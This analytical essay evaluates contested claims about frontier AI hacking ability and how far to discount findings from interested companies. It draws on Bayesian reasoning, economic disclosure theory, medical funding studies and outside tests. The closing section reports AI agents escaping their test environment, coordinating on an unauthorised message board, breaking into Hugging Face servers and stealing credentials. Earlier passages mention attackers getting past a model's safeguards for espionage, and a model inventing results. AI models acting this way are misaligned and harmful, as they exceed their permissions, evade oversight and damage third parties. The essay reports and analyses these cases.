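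Tentler's objection is based on a misreading of Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure, which was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. A model can do nine tenths of the work in a campaign that mostly fails, as this one did. Tentler's experience of unreliable models is consistent with Anthropic's caveat about invented results. The objection that the techniques were old doesn't contradict the report either, since Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers used common tools. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos told TechRadar that defenders faced nothing new but would have much less time to spot an attack.

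The Stack recalled an earlier mistake that is better evidence of bias than any motive. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and its fix. Clinton responded that he had written for a non-expert audience. The error favoured Anthropic, as did the claim of "thousands of requests per second" that the company corrected in 2025. These two errors justify checking Anthropic's claims carefully, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and the 2024 one concerned a much weaker model.

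### The charge that warnings aim to have rivals regulated

In the espionage report, Anthropic recommended that security teams try using AI for defence, that companies share information about threats, and that AI platforms keep investing in safeguards. It didn't propose a rule against open models, which would have been the best support for LeCun's accusation.

The campaign would also have been a weak argument for restricting open models, since the attackers used a closed model and got past its safeguards. A supporter of closed models could reply that Anthropic was able to notice the attack and ban the accounts, which no developer can do when a model runs on the attacker's own computers.

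LeCun could answer that Anthropic only had to frighten lawmakers and let them draw their own conclusions. Republican committee leaders did cite the report thirteen days after it appeared, when they asked Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Anthropic's Logan Graham testified at the hearing on 17 December, which the committee published as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025). However, the request for testimony did not itself restrict open models.

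Even if Anthropic wanted such a restriction, the espionage campaign could still have happened as described. Companies can use real attacks to argue for self-serving rules, and the right response is to oppose those rules.

Critics on both sides of the regulation debate raise suspicions about motives. LeCun used them to argue that lawmakers were being manipulated. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus endorsed a friend's view that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded from this that governments should oversee releases.

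### Opposite motives

AI companies have reasons to report both high and low scores, so a determined critic can find a bad motive for anything they do.

| What the company does | What a critic can allege |
|---|---|
| Reports strong hacking ability | It is advertising the model |
| Reports weak hacking ability | It is avoiding a capability threshold |
| Withholds the model | It is making the model seem powerful and exclusive |
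| Releases the model | The danger was never real |

If a critic would have accused a company whatever it did, the accusation is not evidence about what the company found. Marcus comes close to making such an accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He had called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model in April hype, and in June he treated the release of Fable 5 as proof of it. He called the pattern "Scare, hype, release" and traced it to GPT-2 in 2019, which several of Anthropic's founders had worked on at OpenAI.

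Marcus's theory is at least partly testable, because it implies that the company will eventually release what it called too dangerous. Anthropic has so far done this only in part, since Fable 5 blocked high-risk security requests. Marcus wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on". The April warning and the June release are consistent if those guardrails worked, but if they were flimsy, either the warning looks insincere or the release looks reckless. The dispute is therefore about how well the guardrails worked, which people can test.

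Critics can avoid the problem by choosing one motive and saying in advance what it predicts. Fair outside tests should give lower scores than the company's own if it is exaggerating its model's capability, and higher scores if it is understating capability to stay below a threshold. The accusation is then worth considering because the results could prove it wrong.

### The critics' own interests

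Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In the same month that he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, OpenAI announced that it would keep its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public, as Schneier noted. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* adds that Altman had signed a warning about human extinction and told Congress that AI needed regulation. His inconsistency doesn't show that his criticism of Anthropic is wrong.

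LeCun worked for Meta, which had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download, so rules against such models would have hurt the company. Hugging Face, whose chief executive publicised AISLE's results, also depends on open models. The writers Marcus and Newport have interests too, because their readers value their scepticism. Murray disclosed funding from Australia's defence department and earlier funding from Google and Facebook.

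Nearly all of these objections come from critics who also have motives, so if a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute the objections as well as the findings. It makes more sense to judge each objection by the evidence and arguments that a reader can check without trusting the critic.

| Critic | Interest | What readers can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Sells competing models | Nothing about what Mythos can do |
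| LeCun | Worked for a developer of open models | Whether Anthropic backed rules against open models |
| AISLE | Sells a competing product | Its published tests |
| Marcus and Newport | Readers who value scepticism | Test conditions and benchmark scores |
| Murray | Government and past industry funding | Whether the report contains indicators |

Murray and Beaumont make the same objection, and by this standard it holds up completely. AISLE's tests are useful evidence despite the company's interest, as long as readers notice how much help the models got. Altman's comparison contains nothing that readers can check.

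### Alexander's reply

By October 2026 critics were making the same accusation about warnings of human extinction, as Serazio (2026) did in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander rejected accusations of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

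To show what outside experts think, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also names people who left AI companies to warn about the dangers, some of whom gave up valuable shares. These views aren't evidence about hacking ability, because a researcher can fear extinction without knowing whether Mythos found thousands of serious flaws. But the same reasoning applies to hacking if outsiders have tested the model themselves, because the publisher's motive matters much less when people who gain nothing from a high score also get one.

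Alexander's point about earlier warnings answers the charge of insincerity well. Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, so he can't have invented the worry to sell Mythos. He could still be biased, even if he is sincere.

The argument that AI companies would be foolish to deliberately exaggerate their products' dangers is much less convincing for hacking than for extinction. The risk of extinction attracts few customers, but many will pay for a product that finds the holes in their software before criminals do. Exaggerating that ability could be profitable, at least until customers tried the product.

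## How far to discount a finding from an interested source

A publisher's motive can reduce how much a finding should change a reader's mind, but it can't refute the finding. The size of the reduction depends on how often the publisher would have made the same claim if it were false. Readers can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative guesses, not measurements of any company.

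### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's new model is a large advance in hacking ability. The company then announces that it is. If the model is a large advance, there was a 90% chance of this announcement. If it isn't, there was still a 60% chance, because the company wants customers and its staff may believe their own publicity.

Now imagine 1,000 such models. The company announces 270 of the 300 real advances, but it also announces 420 of the 700 ordinary models as advances. Only 270 of its 690 announcements are true, which is 39%. As a formula:

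P(advance, given the announcement) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The announcement therefore raises the reader's belief from 30% to only 39%. A neutral source might make the same false claim 10% of the time, and its announcement would raise the belief to 79%. If the claim ran against the source's interest, the chance of a false claim might be 5%, and the belief would rise to 89%.

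| Chance that the source announces an advance that isn't real | Reader who starts at 10% | Reader who starts at 30% | Reader who starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (claim against its interest) | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 10% (neutral source) | 50% | 79% | 93% |
| 60% (interested source) | 14% | 39% | 69% |
| 90% (announces an advance whatever it finds) | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Two readers can agree about a company's motives and still disagree about its model because they started with different beliefs about the model. In the third row, one reader ends at 14% and another at 69%.

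The last row shows the largest discount that a motive can justify on its own. If the company would have made the announcement whether or not the claim was true, the announcement should leave the reader's belief unchanged. It should make the reader more doubtful than before only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which is hard to imagine. So a critic who concludes from Anthropic's commercial interests that Mythos Preview is ordinary must already have thought so or have other evidence.

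The 89% for a claim against interest is a bit high, because a company that dislikes a finding will sometimes keep quiet about it even when it is true. The result depends on the ratio between the chance that the company would announce a real advance and the chance that it would announce a false one. If the first chance is only 45%, belief rises to 79%, the same as for the neutral source. A company's interest is also easy to misjudge. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra brought publicity and delayed the release by only a few weeks, so it was less against the company's interest than it looks, and 5% would be too low for the chance that OpenAI would give the rating if it were false.

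The same discount applies to reassuring findings. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is above a capability threshold, and its maker reports that it is below. A model that is below gets this report 95% of the time, whoever tests it. If a neutral tester wrongly gave the report to 10% of models above the threshold, its report would lower the chance that this one is above to 4%. If the maker, which wants to avoid the safeguards required above the threshold, wrongly gave it to half of them, its report would lower the chance only to 18%.

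Some claims from the same company are also more likely to be false than others. The chance should be very low for the claim of 271 Firefox fixes, which Mozilla could have denied, and much higher for Anthropic's claim about how much of the espionage work AI did. Anthropic has too few known errors to estimate either chance precisely.

### What confirmation adds

Suppose an outside tester examines the model and confirms the claim, and that the tester had an 80% chance of confirming it if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Confirmation is then eight times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 270:420 (39%) to 2,160:420 (84%), which more than offsets the discount for the company's motive. If the tester had failed to confirm the claim, its probability would have fallen from 39% to about 12%, well below what the motive alone could justify.

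Few confirmations warrant a factor of eight. A partner that got early access and sells related services might confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 45% of the time, which is a factor of only two and raises belief to 56%. MITRE's entry on the espionage campaign repeats Anthropic's account and would have done so whether or not the account was true, so its factor is close to one. A second confirmation multiplies the odds again only if it rests on separate evidence.

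Sometimes the size of the discount makes no practical difference. Suppose a bank can pay $1 million to search its software for flaws, and the search would save it $5 million if the model is as good as announced and nothing otherwise. The search is worthwhile if the chance that the model is that good is above 20%. A bank that put the chance at 30% before the announcement should already have begun searching, so it doesn't need to settle whether the chance is now 39% or 79%.

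### Claims that nobody can check

Economists have studied how much an interested party can communicate to an audience that knows about the interest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two approaches. In one, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In the other, it can make any claim, and the audience cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the second approach in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that a biased party can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

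*Module 4*, a set of teaching slides by Jiang (2025), works through a simple case that fits an AI company well enough. A model's true hacking ability, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company knows m, while the reader hears only what the company says and then estimates m as y. The reader wants y to equal m and loses (y − m)². The company wants y to exceed m by b, its bias, and loses (y − m − b)². Both sides know b, and there is no penalty for lying. In this example, b = 0.1.

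Readers can't rely on exact figures in this setting. If they believed them, a company with a true ability of 0.5 would report 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more to compensate, and the figures would stop meaning anything.

Two vague messages, "low" and "high", do survive. Call the dividing line a. A reader who hears "low" estimates a/2, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" estimates (a + 1)/2. A company exactly on the line must find the two messages equally good, or the line would move. Its preferred estimate, a + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the reader's two estimates:

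a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 1)/2] = a/2 + 0.25, so a = 0.3

The reader estimates a company's ability at 0.15 if it reports "low" and 0.65 if it reports "high". A company with a true ability of 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. It still truthfully reports "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. Reporting "high" would raise the estimate too far, as when a company oversells a model and then has to deal with disappointed customers or alarmed officials.

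At this level of bias, the company can't credibly send a third message. With a bias of 0.05 it could send three, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it could communicate nothing. Even two messages reduce the reader's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 with no information to 0.031. So when the bias is moderate, the theory doesn't support ignoring everything an interested source says.

If nobody can check Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign, a reader should take it to mean only "most of the work". In an example where an interested source in effect reports either "low" or "high" on a scale from 0 to 1, "low" is more informative because it narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken (2003), who studied stock analysts whom investors suspect of bias.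 Bad news from such an analyst can be credible when good news isn't. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's admission that Claude invented some of its results in the campaign deserves more trust than the 80 to 90% estimate.

AI companies' opposing incentives may help readers. Suppose the wish for sales produces a bias of 0.3 and the fear of regulation produces an opposite bias of 0.2. With the first incentive alone, the company's statements would be uninformative, but with both, the net bias is 0.1 and the company can send the two messages. This works only if readers know roughly what the net bias is. If they can't tell which incentive is stronger, they don't know which way to correct.

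Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that there is always another stable outcome, which economists call babbling. Readers ignore every message, which leaves the sender no reason to make its messages informative, so readers are right to ignore them. Newport's advice to "almost entirely discount" unverified claims could lead there if everybody followed it, because a company that knew nobody would believe its unverified statements would have no reason to word them carefully.

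Lying has consequences for real companies that the model leaves out. Customers eventually try the product, and false statements can bring lawsuits or fines, so a company's claims should be more reliable than the model implies. However, the model also assumes that the company wants readers to be only slightly wrong. A company that wanted the highest possible estimate whatever the truth would always send the "high" message, and readers would learn nothing from it.

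### Evidence that a publisher withholds

The result is different when the publisher can't lie but can choose what to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so a false label would be pointless, but the seller can still be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague and might as well reveal the exact number.

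Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he leaves out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Anthropic's silence doesn't show that its proof of thousands of serious flaws is poor. Grossman and Milgrom seem to support the critics who object to the missing evidence, but both assume that disclosure has no downside, that the audience can tell when something is missing, and that the seller knows the facts. Those conditions don't hold here.

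Disclosing unpatched flaws does serious harm because it helps attackers, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's findings were unpatched at launch. An honest company with excellent evidence would therefore have withheld nearly all of it, just as a bluffing company would.

Suppose a company would withhold the details 99% of the time if its claim were true, and always if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader who was at 39% after the announcement would still be at 39%, to the nearest percentage point, after the company's silence. Once the flaws have been fixed, a company with a true claim might withhold the details only 5% of the time, and continued silence would then reduce the reader's belief to about 3%. So it was reasonable to excuse the missing details in April 2026, but it becomes less reasonable as more of the flaws are patched.

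Security doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts behind a score, the total cost of a search, the date of the tested model or the rate of false alarms, because these are of little use to an attacker. Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic hadn't disclosed its rate of false alarms. Readers can apply Grossman's reasoning to such gaps and assume that the missing number is unflattering. They should do so cautiously, because the company may never have measured it, in which case it isn't hiding a bad result.

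Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. This is a good way to read the handful of flaws that Anthropic described at length. A reader who treats them as the best of the collection will not be misled, even without knowing how the company chose them, whereas treating them as typical would probably lead the reader to overestimate the thousands of others.

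### Proof that can wait

Companies can partly solve the disclosure problem by committing to their evidence now and revealing it later. Anthropic took this approach when it published hashes, or cryptographic fingerprints, for some of the unpatched flaws it had found. The method works because changing a single letter of a document completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash. If the document is very short, the company should add random text before hashing it, because an attacker could otherwise guess likely contents until one matched.

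Fingerprints also let readers count the documents a company has not released. If it publishes 100 fingerprints and has released only 60 documents when all the fixes are out, everyone can see that 40 are missing. This restores one of Milgrom's conditions, and readers can fairly assume that the 40 were disappointing. The method is much less effective if the company fingerprints only its best findings, so the company should also state its total number of findings.

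The people who maintain a program's code can confirm a flaw without publishing it. Their confirmation is excellent evidence that the flaw exists, but much weaker evidence that the model is a large advance. A FreeBSD maintainer also confirmed a bug that AISLE had found with a cheap model. If ordinary models given enough computing time would find many real bugs too, then a confirmed bug is almost as likely whether or not the new model is a large advance. Maintainers also usually can't tell how much people helped the model.

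An independent group can test the more ambitious claim by running the new model and older ones on the same tasks with the same budget. A difference that appears under those conditions is hard to attribute to the maker's choices. If the model is restricted, however, the group needs permission from the company whose claim it is checking. The group can at least reduce the company's influence by choosing its tasks before it sees any results and publishing whatever it finds.

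None of these methods works well for the espionage report, because there is no flaw to patch and no experiment to repeat. Outsiders could check its claims only by reviewing the logs.

### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the best measurements of how much a sponsor's interest affects published findings, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and other funders often test the same drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

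| Outcome | Industry-funded studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not graded in the summary |

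If half of the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-funded ones did. Roughly a fifth of those favourable industry results would then not have occurred under independent funding. This bias is real, but far too small to justify ignoring sponsored research. The harms figure is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

Lundh and colleagues found that standard signs of poor method, such as flawed randomisation, didn't explain why industry-funded studies reported more favourable results. Those studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But industry-funded papers more often drew conclusions that their own results didn't support. Readers of AI findings have the same reason to check an announcement against the technical report behind it.

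These ratios can't prove that funding causes the difference. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs they expect to work, or choose weak drugs to compare them with. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

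Most of this effect came from selective publication. Companies seem to have run similar trials to everyone else, but trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide an unfavorable result, but other rules and practices were also changing in those years.

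In an experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, physicians had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and the most confidence in those funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to NEJM Clinician. They marked down even large, well-designed trials. Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying and argued that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reported. Oostrom's results partly support the physicians. A perfectly rigorous trial can still mislead if the sponsor ran several and only the most favourable was published, and readers can't detect this from the published trial, however carefully they read it.

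An AI company can do the same thing more easily. It can run a model on ten benchmarks in a week and announce only the three best scores, all accurate. Medicine's remedy would be to register the tests beforehand and publish every result. CAISI did part of this when it committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek's model.

The effect may be larger or smaller in AI than in medicine. Drug trials use standard measures of success, and regulators review many of the trials. An AI company can choose its own tasks, tools, budget and scoring rule, which leaves more room for bias. But a software maker can sometimes confirm an AI-discovered flaw within days, while a large drug trial takes years. An exploit also either works or doesn't, so a claim that a model produced one is harder to distort than a claim about the average improvement in patients' moods.

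A bigger problem is that readers of an AI company's results often don't know the direction of the bias. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, so readers of its trials know which way to adjust. If an AI company had understated a hacking score, dividing that score by 1.27 would make the error worse.

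## How disputed findings compared with independent evidence

Researchers, a government institute and the maintainers of popular software have checked several disputed claims about AI hacking ability. None is perfectly neutral, but they gain less from a high or low score than the companies that sell the models. Their evidence mostly supports what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits, but is less clear about its skill at finding flaws. Some evidence also addresses the opposite accusation, that OpenAI rated one of its models too low.

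### Exploit development

In June 2026, Epoch AI published the broadest check. It combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), so a model improving at the usual pace would have reached its level in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The ranking of the two models is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest, because some of the uncertainty comes from the trend line, which is the same for both.

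Epoch AI collected published scores, some from the companies' own system cards, so a publisher's choices could still affect the index. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests. One of these, Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench, tests whether models can steal from 405 programs that hold cryptocurrency. For another, ExploitBench, outsiders can download the full records of the other models' runs but not those of the April version of Mythos Preview. On a third, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026). That lead is clear but smaller than talk of a leap might suggest.

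The fourth set came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model directly. Its simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

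Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models had been equally good, Mythos Preview would have come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. Epoch AI used The Last Ones in its index, so the two findings aren't fully independent. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed the harder Cooling Tower simulation, which no other model had completed and which Epoch AI left out of its calculation.

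Sceptics who called GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview had evidence from AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a narrow skill. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on these tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put that gap within the margin of error. So the two models were about equal on short tasks, but they differed when they had to link dozens of steps and when AISI tested the version that partners were using.

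AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test was too easy to show how far above the trend it was. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limited the amount of text each model could process, and it acknowledged that this limit understates what models can do.

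Other companies were also improving quickly, and Anthropic's lead was short. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI advertises this result beside AISI's first score for GPT-5.5, 2 in 10, rather than the 3 in 10 that AISI reported in May. In June Anthropic had predicted that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That prediction looks reasonable so far, although this is only one rival.

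These tests can't establish how Mythos Preview would perform against a well-run organisation, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Vulnerability discovery

Most exploit benchmarks describe the flaw to the model, so a high score is little evidence that the model could have found it. Epoch AI therefore looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had publicly recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

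The rise coincides with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending on searches. If a company finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 it spends, raising its monthly spending from $10,000 to $36,000 could increase its count from 10 flaws to as many as 36 without a better model. Nobody has published what each organisation spent before and after Anthropic offered its partners free use of the model, so the counts don't show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

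Firefox has the most detailed record. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in two weeks, of which Mozilla rated 14, or 64%, as high severity. Mythos Preview then found 271, of which 180, or 66%, had that rating, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The flaws the newer model found weren't noticeably more serious on average. Mozilla's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and reached 423 in April.

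Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months, but it made a small sample public early so that outsiders could judge its claims. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls the selection "somewhat arbitrary". Anyone can use the reports to check that those flaws were real, but not whether an older model would have found them with the same effort.

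In November Mozilla also rated 81 flaws found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber as high severity, a rating it uses for flaws that ordinary browsing can trigger, such as a visit to a web page. OpenAI reported the ratings, but Mozilla could easily have denied them. The 81 flaws are good evidence that GPT-6 Cyber can find serious problems and that the work with Mythos Preview had missed many.

They are weaker evidence for the model's Critical rating, which concerns attacks as well as discovery. OpenAI claims that the model helped develop exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. That claim is more relevant to the rating, but the Indian Express attributes the figures to OpenAI alone.

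The closest thing to a discovery test with fixed conditions is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models look for flaws in open-source code and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. This suggests a solid improvement, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the claim. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

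### The curl scans

The best-known evidence against Mythos Preview came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of a scan from someone with access to the model. The report he received on 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, though Epoch AI counts all four as false alarms. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

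In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote of Mythos Preview that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found better flaws than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous 8 to 10 months. He added that curl was only one codebase and that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI similarly concluded that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found in curl.

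Later discoveries make it unlikely that curl had few flaws left to find. By late May the project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and it expected to have published 30 for the year by the end of June. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it had confirmed 81 by November. Unless most of the later ones were introduced by new code, the May scan missed dozens of flaws. One scan of unknown cost can't show the best that Mythos Preview could do, but it shows that a scan with a very strong model can return a short list while many flaws remain.

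A second scan is more awkward for Anthropic. In early November its free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, 44 of them low severity and one medium. Curl's maintainers confirmed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all low severity. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified real problems. Three others were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg praised the reports' quality but found them "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability".

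Anthropic's April claim of thousands of serious flaws relied on an 89% match between its model's severity ratings and those of human experts. In curl, the maintainers agreed exactly with the scanner on 4 of 45 findings, or 9%. The comparison is harsh because the April sample contained the flaws that looked most severe, while nearly all of the curl findings were borderline. Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, and the scanner may use a different model. Still, the curl result is a good reason not to apply the 89% figure to every kind of flaw and every program.

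Maintainers also have an incentive to rate vulnerabilities as less severe, because that makes their software look safer. Stenberg admits that he takes criticism of curl personally. But the project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in a year, so it is evidently willing to acknowledge them.

Curl's records also suggest that AI systems were getting better at finding vulnerabilities before Anthropic's announcement. Stenberg says high-quality reports began arriving in large numbers in about March 2026. By late May, reports were coming in four to five times as fast as in 2024, from researchers using many different AI tools.

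### What security professionals thought

AJ Vicens of Reuters interviewed security specialists in May and reported that early fears of a surge in hacking looked overstated. The interviews were not a poll, and most of the people he quoted either worked for companies that sell security products or had early access to Mythos Preview. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went well beyond what anyone knew about the model's effect on real attacks.

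A researcher with early access told Vicens that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The harder job was checking the bugs and fixing them without breaking anything. The same researcher said Mythos Preview could find more bugs than earlier models, and with simpler instructions, which suggests it gives more uplift to people with little skill. Anthony Grieco of Cisco said the model helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, as Epoch AI also found.

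Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security vendor Halcyon, said most threats still didn't rely on AI at all. Her view deserves extra weight because her company would gain more from the opposite claim.

These specialists were mainly disputing the reaction to Mythos Preview, so their comments are compatible with Anthropic's test results. The comments do count against the idea that the model put everyone in immediate danger. The quiet weeks after the launch are poor evidence on that point because Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. Vicens also reported one sign of danger from AI in general, Google's announcement on 11 May that a major criminal group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale.

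### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-5.6 Sol's rating

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious evidence that a company may have understated its model's ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke in, as High in cybersecurity, not Critical. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. According to OpenAI's launch post, Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in tests on Firefox and Chromium but had not produced a full working attack.

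Evidence for the attack comes from Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later found stolen credentials among the models' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

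The attack required real skill. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied program packages to their test environment. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI concluded in July that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". That is a fair reading, and it partly answers the objection that AISI's networks were unrealistic.

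It is much less clear how much of this Sol could have done. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the best account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and 5%, or about 35, were copies of Sol.

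The unreleased model also did the hardest work. It developed the main route into Hugging Face and took control of the servers. One Sol agent ran code on another Hugging Face server after reproducing an exploit that other agents had already worked out, but it failed to get broader access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI's first public statement had named Sol first and described the attack as the work of "a combination" of models, which could easily have led readers to overestimate Sol's role.

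The break-in therefore doesn't show that Sol had reached the Critical level. Sol mostly used what the stronger model had found. Hugging Face also may not have been a hardened target, as the definition of Critical requires, since the agents relied partly on user credentials that anyone could find on the internet.

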